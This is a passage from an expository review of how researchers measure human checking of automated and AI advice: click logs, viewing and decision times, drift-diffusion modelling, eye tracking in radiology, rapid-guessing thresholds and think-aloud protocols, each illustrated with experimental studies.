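Operators who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent the same time per reading as on earlier faults. Before the false diagnosis, the two groups had not differed in time per reading. Unlike the number of readings, time per reading therefore distinguished the two groups once the aid was wrong. But the operators who slowed down probably did so after noticing something odd, so making others look for longer might not help them notice it.

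### Three routes to the same error

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tried to find out why people who checked everything still made errors. They gave 88 students the most automated version of the aid and stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis. They then asked which readings the person had opened and what the critical ones had shown. By comparing the answers with the click log, they identified three ways in which the 11 people who followed the aid had gone wrong.

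| Route | Needed readings opened | What the person could report | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | Some | Not used to classify | 6 |
| Looking without taking in | All | Could not correctly report what the readings showed | 4 |
| Discounting contrary evidence | All | Correctly reported the contradiction | 1 |

Three of the four people who looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings he had opened were related. The one person who discounted the evidence knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 people who rejected the false diagnosis, all but four could recall all the readings they had checked.

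Only one of the 11 decided to trust the machine over the evidence, which is how people often imagine overreliance. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) instead gives attention a central role, and finds that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for it. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for these errors, because participants in the second experiment had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without the aid before they could take part, as Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey explain in an earlier report, *Misuse of automation*.

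The distinction between the last two routes is less certain because the questions came after the decision. Someone who saw the low flow and accepted the diagnosis anyway might later remember the flow as normal, since that fits the choice. That person would belong with the discounter. But the log shows that five of the 11 had opened everything, so a reminder to open more readings could not have helped them.

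The experiment also exposed half of the participants to a single failure of the aid at the start. Only two of those 44 followed the later false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Manzey and colleagues attribute the improvement to more thorough checking, based on the two groups that worked with the aid longest. In those groups, an early failure raised the share of necessary readings that people opened from 92.0% to 97.4%, but almost as many people followed the false diagnosis (two of 22 with the early failure and three of 22 without it). Nearly all of the improvement came from the two groups that had worked with the aid only briefly, where none of 22 followed the false diagnosis with the early failure and six of 22 did without it. Seeing a failure seems to have helped, but the results do not establish that it helped by making people open more readings.

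### Drug references that students opened

The control-room operators had to interpret a few instrument readings. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, studied a task closer to reading a source. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe a list of medicines for simulated patients. In each scenario, one medicine was dangerous for that patient, and the students had to leave it out. They could open a page from a standard drug reference for any medicine on the list.

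In some scenarios, software gave correct alerts. In others, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. In a third set, the students had no software support. The researchers told the students that alerts could be wrong and to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

When the software was wrong, students who did not open the relevant reference were more likely to prescribe the dangerous medicine and to withhold the safe one. But 46% of students with incorrect support missed the prescribing error despite opening the reference that would have revealed it. Of the students who opened the reference that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% acted on the alert anyway.

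Even with no alerts, 35% of students missed the error despite opening the right page, so the software was not responsible for all of these failures. A drug reference does not mention the particular patient, so a student has to connect a warning on the page with an allergy, a test result or another detail in the patient's history. Some students may have skimmed the page, and others may have read it carefully without making the connection, but Lyell and colleagues did not ask them what they had read.

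Lyell and colleagues think opening the reference very likely prevented errors, but students who were already suspicious of a medicine had more reason to look it up.

### Why viewing time cannot sort individuals

Lyell and colleagues also measured the share of each task that students spent viewing references, in scenarios where they opened at least one. It averaged 24.7% when students missed a prescribing error and 28.4% when they did not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.035). The difference was similar for false alerts, with 23.6% when students acted on them and 29.7% when they made no error.

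A gap of 3.7 percentage points is about six seconds in the median short scenario and twelve in the median long one. Other factors affected viewing time much more. Students spent 33.6% of their time on references when they had three medicines to prescribe and 19.5% when they had eight. A student who spent 20% of the time on references may therefore have been careless, or may just have had many medicines to prescribe.

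With hundreds of observations, the difference between two averages can be statistically significant even when the individual values in the two groups overlap almost completely. The test result that Lyell and colleagues report implies a gap of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, if the two groups were about equal in size. Suppose someone picked one scenario with a missed error and one without, and guessed that the missed error was in the one with less viewing time. With a gap of that size, the guess would be right about 56% of the time. A supervisor who classified single scenarios by the best possible viewing-time cutoff would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

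### Tumours that radiologists looked at and missed

An eye tracker can come close to establishing that someone looked at the evidence, which a click can't do. Radiologists have used eye tracking for decades to study why readers miss abnormalities in medical images. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early study by Kundel and Nodine of lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on chest X-rays. In about 30% of the misses, the reader never looked directly at the nodule. In about 25%, the reader looked at or near it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the reader looked for longer, and they concluded that the reader had noticed the nodule and wrongly dismissed it.

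These three groups resemble the three routes in the control room, but the boundary between the last two is imprecise. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cutoff in milliseconds may put errors in the wrong group. The proportion of errors in each group may also have changed. Most of the older studies used single flat images, whereas *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that radiologists now often scroll through stacks of images.

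Readers often looked at a nodule for more than a second and still failed to report it. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, this happened with 65% of missed nodules. Readers spent an average of 3.1 seconds on the missed nodules they looked at. When they correctly passed over a healthy area, they did so within the first second in 50% to 80% of cases. So they tended to look longer at the nodules they missed than at the healthy areas they correctly passed over.

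Gaze is therefore useful for identifying places that deserve another look. In work that the same review describes, readers' overall performance improved by 16% when they saw an image a second time with feedback on where their gaze had lingered. But long gaze was not a sign of correct judgement, because readers also looked long and often at healthy spots that they mistook for nodules.

People can also miss something because they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. The official who opened the collision statistics to see whether the numbers matched had a similarly narrow aim and could have missed much else on the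 page.

Computer advice can change what radiologists conclude from an image they are already looking at. *Augmentation or erosion* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Nobody had to click to see the mammograms, so a log of opened evidence would have shown full access for every radiologist, even when the rating was wrong.

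### Recent tests with AI systems

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) nearly repeated the control-room test with a language model. They asked 162 people to judge 15 short answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an explanation by a second AI. The researchers had told this second AI to justify the answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. They discarded responses from people who had not opened the material, so everyone in the analysis had a nearly complete record of checking.

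The acceptance and accuracy rates in the paper, together with the 30% share of wrong answers, give approximate values of H, F, d′ and c:

| Material opened | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.35 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.07 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.16 |

People who had the whole article open still accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers, even though the article contradicted those answers. People given the AI explanation accepted more than half. A log of opened material would look much the same for all three groups. The groups also differed little in how well they told right answers from wrong ones, so the explanation seems mainly to have made people more willing to accept any answer. However, the d′ for the explanation group is imprecise because its H was so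 close to 100%. Participants judged between 81% and 86% of the answers correctly, depending on the group. They did worse on the nine answers that were lists or summaries, such as an article's main finding, than on the six that were single facts, such as the location of a study.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which an AI recommended treatments, some of them unsafe. Physicians looked more at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones and stopped them more often, but they did not stop all of them. They looked at the AI's explanations equally whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe.

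Brain recordings have a related limitation. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 27 people as they viewed AI-generated text, some of it false. The researchers could reliably predict from the recordings which content was false only when the participant had recognised it as false. The laboratory sample was small, but the result suggests that when readers miss a false statement, their brains may not react to it in a way that such recordings can detect. The missed nodules, by contrast, often did hold the reader's gaze. A nodule looks different from its surroundings, whereas a false sentence may look odd only to someone who knows the facts.

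### Missing checks and completed checks

Suppose an AI's answer is wrong and only one page reveals the mistake. A reader who never opened that page, and had no other way of knowing, cannot have judged the answer on its merits, even if she rejected it, because her verdict would have been the same whatever the page said. A reader who did open the page may have studied it, skimmed it, or understood it and then ignored it, and the log would be the same in each case. We can therefore infer much less about a reader's judgement from an opened page than from an unopened one.

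How often people follow a false diagnosis after checking all the evidence depends on the people and the task. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, at least 31% of those who checked everything followed it. In the second, at least 6% (five of 82) did, perhaps because participants had an extra practice session and half of them had already seen the aid fail. Researchers therefore can't tell how likely someone was to miss the error just from knowing that they opened all the readings.

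People who check more tend to make better decisions. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, and those who checked its recommendations more intensively chose more suitable applicants. Telling participants that the system could make errors increased their checking, but the link between checking and better choices was only a correlation.

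A missing check is also less informative when people have other ways to find the error. In the shorter scenarios without alerts, students in the study by Lyell and colleagues did not clearly miss more errors when they left the relevant reference closed, possibly because some already knew the medicine. An incomplete log will also count checks as missing when people made them elsewhere, as a link tracker would have done in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

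## Time spent reading and deciding

If a person judges an argument without opening a source, a click log contains nothing about how she judged it. But a program can record the time she takes as easily as a click. Researchers often interpret a longer time as a sign of more thought, although the official spent four minutes on the speed-limit argument and still accepted it.

### What the clock measures

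Researchers time three intervals. Time on page, or dwell time, runs from when a page or passage appears until the reader leaves it. Time to first answer runs from when a question appears until the person gives her own answer, before she has seen any advice. Time after advice runs from when the AI's output appears until she makes her final decision.

Idle time can lengthen all three measures. It affects time on page most, because the reader doesn't have to do anything until she leaves. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people labelled tutoring data with an AI's help, and the researchers timed each task as the interval between submissions. A few participants disconnected, did something else and came back later, which produced some extreme times. Researchers can drop or cap such values, or use medians instead of averages, but these methods only deal with long absences and can't distinguish thirty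 seconds spent looking at a phone from thirty seconds of thought.

Text length mostly affects time on page and time after advice, since a long explanation takes longer to read even for someone who doesn't think about it. Time to first answer also depends on the length of the question. Reading speed varies between people too. A 300-word argument takes 75 seconds at 240 words a minute and two minutes at 150, so someone who spends two minutes on it may have read it once, slowly, or read it quickly and thought about it for 45 seconds. Dividing the time by the word count corrects for length but not for reading speed. Comparing a reader's speed with her usual speed is better, although unfamiliar words will also slow her down.

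Measured decision time also depends on when the timer starts. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) displayed each explanation word by word and started the timer only when the whole text had appeared. The recorded time therefore excludes much of the reading, and it may also exclude some of the thinking, because people could begin to decide while the words were still appearing.

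### Why a long time is ambiguous

Even perfectly accurate timing would leave a deeper problem, which the drift-diffusion model from cognitive psychology makes precise. The model describes how people choose between two answers. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that psychologists apply it to speeded two-choice tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence over time, and the running total fluctuates until it reaches one of two boundaries. The person then gives the answer that corresponds to that boundary.

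Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, describe three quantities that determine how long a decision takes and how it ends. The drift rate, v, is the average evidence gained per unit of time, which depends on the quality of the information and how efficiently the person processes it. The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two decision boundaries, and it is larger for a cautious person. Non-decision time covers everything else, such as taking in the text and pressing the button. Caution here means wanting more evidence before giving *either* answer, so it differs from the response criterion, c, which measures reluctance to accept.

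Suppose that the total starts midway between the boundaries, that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, and that a positive v points towards the correct answer. Then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(av/2)

The function tanh levels off at 1 for large inputs and is nearly equal to its input for small ones, so the mean decision time approaches a²/4 as v approaches zero. The table gives some cases, in arbitrary units of time and without non-decision time.

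| Reader | v | a | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has some ability to judge the argument, hasty | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.9 |
| Has the same ability, cautious | 0.5 | 4 | 88% | 3.0 |
| Gets no useful evidence from the argument, cautious | 0 | 4 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Finds a bad argument persuasive, cautious | −0.5 | 4 | 12% | 3.0 |
| Expert, cautious | 2 | 4 | Over 99.9% | 1.0 |

The reader who is guessing takes longest. The cautious reader who falls for a persuasive bad argument takes exactly as long as the cautious reader who judges well, and the expert takes about as long as the hasty reader. Their times alone are therefore not enough to rank these readers by how well they judge.

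Caution helps only if the reader can tell good arguments from bad ones. With a drift rate (v) of −0.5, a hasty reader would be right 27% of the time. Doubling her boundary separation would lower that to 12%, because the extra time lets more misleading evidence accumulate.

The same point holds for discrimination. Suppose that evidence drifts at 0.5 towards acceptance when an argument is sound and at 0.5 towards rejection when it is unsound. Doubling a from 2 to 4 raises the reader's acceptance of sound arguments (H) from 73% to 88% and lowers her acceptance of unsound ones (F) from 27% to 12%, so her d′ rises from about 1.2 to 2.4. If the unsound arguments are just as persuasive as the sound ones, evidence drifts towards acceptance for both, and H and F both rise from 73% to 88%. Her d′ stays at zero, and the longer deliberation only makes her more inclined to accept any argument, with c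 falling from about −0.6 to −1.2.

Researchers can separate caution from ability if they have more data than response times alone. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove use equations that recover all three quantities from a person's accuracy and the average and spread of her response times on correct answers. But this method requires an answer key, and a researcher with one can calculate d′ directly.

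Researchers without an answer key can still fit the model to people's choices by letting each boundary stand for a choice rather than a correct or incorrect answer. *A race to belief* (2025) did this for choices between an AI and a human as sources of information. Evidence drifted towards the AI when the situation called for knowledge (an average rate of −1.26, where negative values favour the AI) and towards the human in social situations (0.70). These rates measure which source people preferred and how strongly, but not whether they were right to prefer it. If the model were fitted to verdicts on AI arguments, it would similarly measure how strongly an argument moved readers towards acceptance, but not whether they should have accepted it.

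The model also greatly simplifies reading by treating it as a steady accumulation of evidence, when a reader may agree with an argument for several minutes and then find a flaw in the last sentence. The table therefore illustrates how ambiguous time can be, and its numbers are not predictions about real readers.

### Less time when the AI agrees

The most detailed timing data on AI explanations come from *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had planned to compare explanation formats, assuming that participants would read the explanations. When it became clear that many hadn't, they analysed the response times to find out what participants had done instead.

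The 283 participants looked at data about 15 Portuguese university students, such as grades and tuition debt, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Depending on the participant's group, it gave no explanation, highlighted the relevant data, showed a bar chart or gave a written explanation. All three explanations contained the same information.

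When the AI agreed with their first answer, people took 54% as long to give their final answer as when it disagreed. They took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text explanation. Spillner and colleagues think much of the difference between formats is the time it takes to read them.

It is less clear whether spending longer changed people's minds. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, though both estimates were very imprecise. The formats that took longest were also the most persuasive. But after adjusting for format, people who spent longer after seeing the advice were only slightly more likely to switch, and the difference could easily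 be due to chance. The text may have changed minds because of how it presented the information, rather than because people spent longer on it.

People were not especially good at judging when to switch either. They switched in 48% of disagreements when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.4. People with no previous experience of AI who read text explanations, the format that quadrupled the time, switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

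Faster final answers were, if anything, more accurate:

| Time taken | First answers correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Slow answers would have been less accurate even if thinking longer did no harm, so their lower accuracy does not show that it did. People answered quickly when the AI agreed with them, so the slow answers included more of the disagreements. An answer shared by a person and an AI that are both fairly accurate is likely to be right. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the accuracy and switching rates above imply that final answers were right about 84% of the time after agreement and about 55% after disagreement.

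Spillner and colleagues also hid an attention test in one explanation, which told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The researchers at first concluded that hardly anyone had taken the task seriously, but participants did about as well as people who did the same task in a laboratory. All of them had also answered that case correctly, in agreement with the AI, before the explanation appeared. They had already judged the case for themselves, so they had little reason to read why the AI agreed.

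A person who decides quickly after seeing advice may therefore have judged independently, if they formed their judgement before the advice appeared. People with a prior judgement may also spend somewhat longer on wrong advice than on right advice, because those who can do a task better than chance disagree with the AI more often when it is wrong, and disagreement slows them down. On the same assumption about errors, Spillner and colleagues' figures imply that people spent roughly a fifth longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones. But the useful signal in this difference comes from the person's own first answer, which the researchers had already recorded.

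### Slower decisions with persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues tested whether more persuasive explanations change how people decide. They asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, either about whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a pupil passed a course. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which were right about 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, while the others also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

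People took longest to decide when they read the extremely persuasive explanations (p = 0.03 for the difference in time across the four groups). Accuracy did not differ detectably (p = 0.44). The length of the explanations probably doesn't account for the delay, because the three styles had similar word counts and timing started only after the full text had appeared. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because times varied a great deal from person to person and the analysis was unplanned.

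Explanations also made people follow the AI more, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The extremely persuasive style did not raise reliance the most, and Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may have found it unconvincing.

The drift-diffusion model suggests one way decisions could become slower without becoming more accurate. Accuracy in the model depends only on the product of v, the rate at which a reader gains useful evidence, and a, the amount of evidence she demands before deciding. If an explanation halves v and she responds by doubling a, her accuracy stays the same but her decision takes four times as long. With a v of 0.5 and an a of 2, she is right 73% of the time and takes 0.9 units of time. With a v of 0.25 and an a of 4, she is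 still right 73% of the time but takes 3.7 units. Her extra effort is real, but it only makes up for an explanation that slows her down. Marusich and colleagues did not fit the model to their data, and their participants may instead have spent the time rereading exaggerated prose.

### Time spent changing one's mind

Some of the time people take after seeing advice may be a result of their decision rather than part of the thinking that led to it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to report the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was over or under 21 and could move the slider before submitting again. About 76% of the AI's predictions were correct.

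People left the slider where it was in 78.6% of the 60,252 responses. When they took longer after the advice, they were more likely to have moved it, and they had moved it further. Taking twice as long went with a rise of about 20 percentage points in the chance of any change. Kovach and colleagues warn against a causal reading, because moving a slider takes time. Someone who decides in one second to trust the AI still has to drag the slider, while someone who keeps her answer only has to click. The longer times are therefore not clear evidence that people who think about advice are more open to it.

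Even when people were already almost sure, the AI agreed, and they left the slider alone, they spent a median of two seconds before submitting. So about two seconds is the minimum for this interface, and a researcher would have to subtract it, along with the time spent moving the slider, to estimate how long people spent thinking.

Kovach and colleagues found that the time people took over their first answer did not predict whether they would change it. By contrast, Spillner and colleagues found that people who took longer over a first answer were less likely to give it up. They suggest that people become attached to answers they have thought about. But their analysis also included the time people took after the advice. When Kovach and colleagues included both times, they too found that a slow first answer went with fewer changes.

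The apparent attachment to well-considered answers may only reflect the fact that some people are slow at everything. Suppose two people each spend five seconds after seeing the advice, but one was slow over her first answer and the other was quick. The slow person has probably just confirmed her answer, since five seconds is short for her. The quick person has probably moved the slider, because she would usually need less time than that just to confirm.

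Participants' answers also moved towards the AI's recommendation in much the same pattern whether it was right or wrong. In this experiment, a long time spent after advice was mainly a sign that a participant had changed her answer, which the researchers could already see from the slider.

### Right and wrong answers that take equally long

If longer thought led to better judgement, right answers should take longer than wrong ones. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared response times for right and wrong answers in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained AI agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each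 of four types of explanation, and a hidden timer recorded how long they took. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Did times differ between right and wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | No (p = 0.90) |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expected | 34.9% | No (p = 0.82) |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | Right answers took longer (p = 0.03) |
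| Image highlighting what influenced the agent | 22.5% | No (p = 0.63) |

Towers and colleagues suggest that people got more from the sentence about the next action if they stopped to imagine how the action would serve each goal. That is plausible, but one result at p = 0.03 in four tests is weak evidence. The video result is more informative than the other two null results, because people could learn something from the video and their right and wrong answers still took equally long.

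People may have been thinking even if their right and wrong answers took equally long. In the simple drift-diffusion model, a reader stops when she has enough evidence for one answer or the other, and her right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions take the same time on average. Neither she nor a researcher can tell from when she stopped whether the evidence misled her.

People who spent longer in total were somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.325), with total time accounting for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between people. Because this is a comparison between people, it could reflect effort, interest in the task or a few participants who rushed. The task also differed from judging an AI's advice, because participants were working out what an agent wanted and had no advice to accept or reject.

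### When slower answers are better: evidence from tests

Educational researchers have studied response time on a much larger scale, because computer-based tests record it for every question. They call the link between time and success the time-on-task effect, and its direction depends on the task. *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues, 2014) examined it in a large computer-based assessment. Slower answers were more likely to be wrong in reading tasks but more likely to be right in problem-solving tasks, especially when the problem was demanding for the person.

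The initial explanation drew on the two-process account of thinking. Skilled readers handle easy texts almost automatically, so slowness is a sign of difficulty, whereas hard problems require deliberate work, so slowness is a sign that someone is doing that work. But *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* reports that a later study found slower answers were more often wrong on matrix puzzles, in which people work out which figure completes a pattern. These puzzles are difficult and need deliberate reasoning, so the theory had predicted that slower answers would be more often right, and the researchers revised it.

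The drift-diffusion model can explain both directions. Slower answers will be better if answers differ mainly in how much evidence people demand, as with the hasty and cautious readers in the table above, but worse if they differ mainly in how quickly the evidence comes. Suppose a cautious reader (a = 4) faces an equal mix of arguments she can judge well (v = 1) and arguments she can't judge at all (v = 0). She gets 98% of the first kind right in 1.9 units of time and 50% of the second kind in 4.0. Her right answers take 2.6 units on average and her wrong ones 3.9, although she is equally careful throughout.

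Differences in ability can also distort the link between time and success. *Automatic for the kids* describes a study of 2,000 Finnish adolescents in which those who reasoned better solved more complex problems and spent longer on them. In *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated*, students who were better at comprehension spent more time on the tasks overall and on the relevant pages.

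Judging an AI's argument could resemble either reading or problem solving, depending on the reader. A statistician may recognise the flaw in the speed-limit argument at once, as she would a misspelled word, while the official would have to work it out. Expert fact-checkers also often read less of a page than novices do. Rewarding longer times would therefore penalise some of the best judges, and one can't tell whether a longer time is a good or bad sign without knowing the reader and the argument.

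### Answers too fast to have been read

Very short times are easier to interpret, because a test-taker who answers a question in one second can't have read it. NWEA's *What happens when test takers disengage* (2019), a brief from an American testing organisation, defines rapid guessing as answering too quickly to have understood the question. Part of the evidence that these answers are guesses is that accuracy drops abruptly when people take less than the minimum time a question needs. *Rapid-guessing behavior* (Wise, 2017) reports that very short times indicate disengagement in both high-stakes and low-stakes tests.

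Researchers identify rapid guesses by setting a time threshold for each question. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a common rule that sets the threshold at 10% of the average time people take on the question, up to a maximum of 10 seconds. In *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, a version of this rule gave thresholds between 1.8 and 5.2 seconds, with a median of 3.0. Response-time effort is the share of questions on which a person exceeds the threshold, and students with low response-time effort tend to do worse on the test.

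Any such threshold misclassifies some responses, because the times of engaged and disengaged people overlap (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026, *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*). *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* estimated the error rate by comparing nine methods with a separate measure of how fast people could react. The methods misclassified between 8% and 10% of responses from Finnish speakers and between 9% and 16% from speakers of other languages. Disengagement is hard to detect in a vocabulary test because a person who knows a word needs almost no time to answer. It should be easier to detect with long arguments, because the minimum reading time is longer.

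But the 10-second ceiling would be far too lenient for long arguments. At 240 words a minute, a person reads 40 words in 10 seconds, so someone who accepted a 300-word argument after reading its first two sentences would count as engaged. A better threshold would start from the time a fast reader needs to finish the text. Someone who accepts the argument in less time has not read all of it, and would have accepted it even if the part she skipped had contained a fatal flaw. That meets the definition of a failure of independent evaluation without any assumption about effort.

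The inference has exceptions. A reader can properly reject an argument after one sentence if that sentence contains a false premise on which the rest depends. She may also have read the argument earlier or in another window. Or she may have worked out the answer before the AI gave it, as many of Spillner and colleagues' participants had. In that study, final answers given in under two seconds were the most accurate. The threshold therefore works best when the reader accepts the AI's argument and that argument is her first encounter with the question.

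Only very short times can be interpreted on their own, and they show only that someone did not read the text. Comparing a reader's time with her usual pace can tell researchers more. For example, the control-room operators who caught the false diagnosis slowed down at the contradictory readings. To detect such a change, researchers need the same person's other reading times.

Enforcing a minimum time doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The interface kept everyone on each car for at least 20 seconds. When the AI was wrong, participants still followed its advice in 56% to 65% of cases, depending on how much of its reasoning they saw.

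## Think-aloud protocols

A think-aloud protocol is a transcript of what a person says while working on a task, together with rules for coding it. If the official had spoken her thoughts, a researcher might have heard her compare the town's figure with the region's. Her reading time and click don't show whether she ever did. Psychologists used the method in classic studies of chess and physics problems, and researchers now use it to study how people decide whether to believe a chatbot.

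### Recording and transcribing speech

Think-aloud instructions ask participants to voice their thoughts without explaining them. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, told participants to say everything they were thinking, without planning or explaining it, "as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself". Participants practised first, and if they fell silent for a few seconds, a researcher reminded them to think aloud. For online sessions, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used a program that measured vocal activity every 20 seconds and told quiet participants to say more.

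Participants give concurrent reports while they do the task and retrospective reports after it. Retrospective reports can't disturb the task, but they depend on memory, as the control-room operators' answers to Manzey and colleagues did.

Software usually makes the first transcript. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, two coders corrected the automatic transcripts while watching the recordings. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (2026), Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha also added descriptions of what people did on screen, because a remark such as "that looks better" means little without them.

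### Does speaking change the thinking?

A protocol would be of little use if talking changed how people judge. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that it needn't. They distinguished three levels of verbalising and claimed that only the third changes the thinking itself. At the first level, a person says words already in her mind, such as a number in a sum. At the second, she puts into words something she holds in another form, such as an image. At the third, she has to select certain thoughts or work out something she would not otherwise attend to, such as her reasons.

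A 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour, according to Wurgaft and colleagues. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but later experiments mostly agree with the result. The result does not cover requests to explain or justify a choice, which can lead people to look for the option that is easiest to defend instead of the best one. An interface that requires written reasons can therefore change a user's judgement as well as record it.

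Wurgaft and colleagues tested the effect of thinking aloud with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, while a silent group solved 53% of the same problems, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). Those who spoke took about seven seconds longer, and the same problems were hard for both groups. The silent group had only 60 people, so thinking aloud may still reduce accuracy slightly. Byrd and colleagues detected no effect among 99 people, but a study of that size could easily miss a small effect.

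Thinking aloud also affects who ends up in the data. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* reports that half of the participants in four online studies dropped out when asked to think aloud, compared with 19% of those asked only to share their screens. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their recordings because the person had said nothing relevant. People willing to talk to a microphone for half an hour may judge AI output differently from others. Having a listener may also change behaviour more than talking does, as the high click rate among participants on Kim and colleagues' video calls suggested.

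### What people cannot report

An older objection is that people don't know why they judge as they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them or failed to notice any influence. In one, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the position they had argued for, but didn't notice the change. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had always held their new view, although their earlier answers were substantially different.

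Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a judgement using a theory about what would plausibly lead someone to it, rather than a memory of making it. Such an explanation is correct only when the theory happens to fit. This is a serious problem for research on AI, since a reader swayed by the mere presence of links, as in Li and Aral's experiment, might sincerely say that she trusted the answer because it was well argued.

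Ericsson and Simon replied that the inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never attended to, so they had to infer an answer. On this view, "Why did you believe it?" is a bad question, but a running report of passing thoughts can still be accurate. This is a persuasive defence of concurrent speech, but it also implies that a protocol will omit any influence the speaker never attends to, however honest the speaker is. If fluent prose makes readers more willing to accept an argument, for example, few of them will report it.

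Ericsson and Simon also give more weight to reports with specific details that fit the other evidence. Someone who says that she broke a problem into subgoals may just be giving a plausible answer. If she immediately names the subgoals, and they fit the problem and the other evidence of how she solved it, her report is harder to explain unless she used them. By the same reasoning, "the region fell by just as much, so the limit may have done nothing" is much stronger evidence of evaluation than "I checked the logic".

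### One remark, three codes

Most remarks fall somewhere between those two. Suppose the official had said this:

> "OK, they lowered the limit and collisions fell by fifteen per cent. [Opens the collision statistics.] Fifteen, yes. And it's about fifteen across the region as well. So the lower limit made the roads safer."

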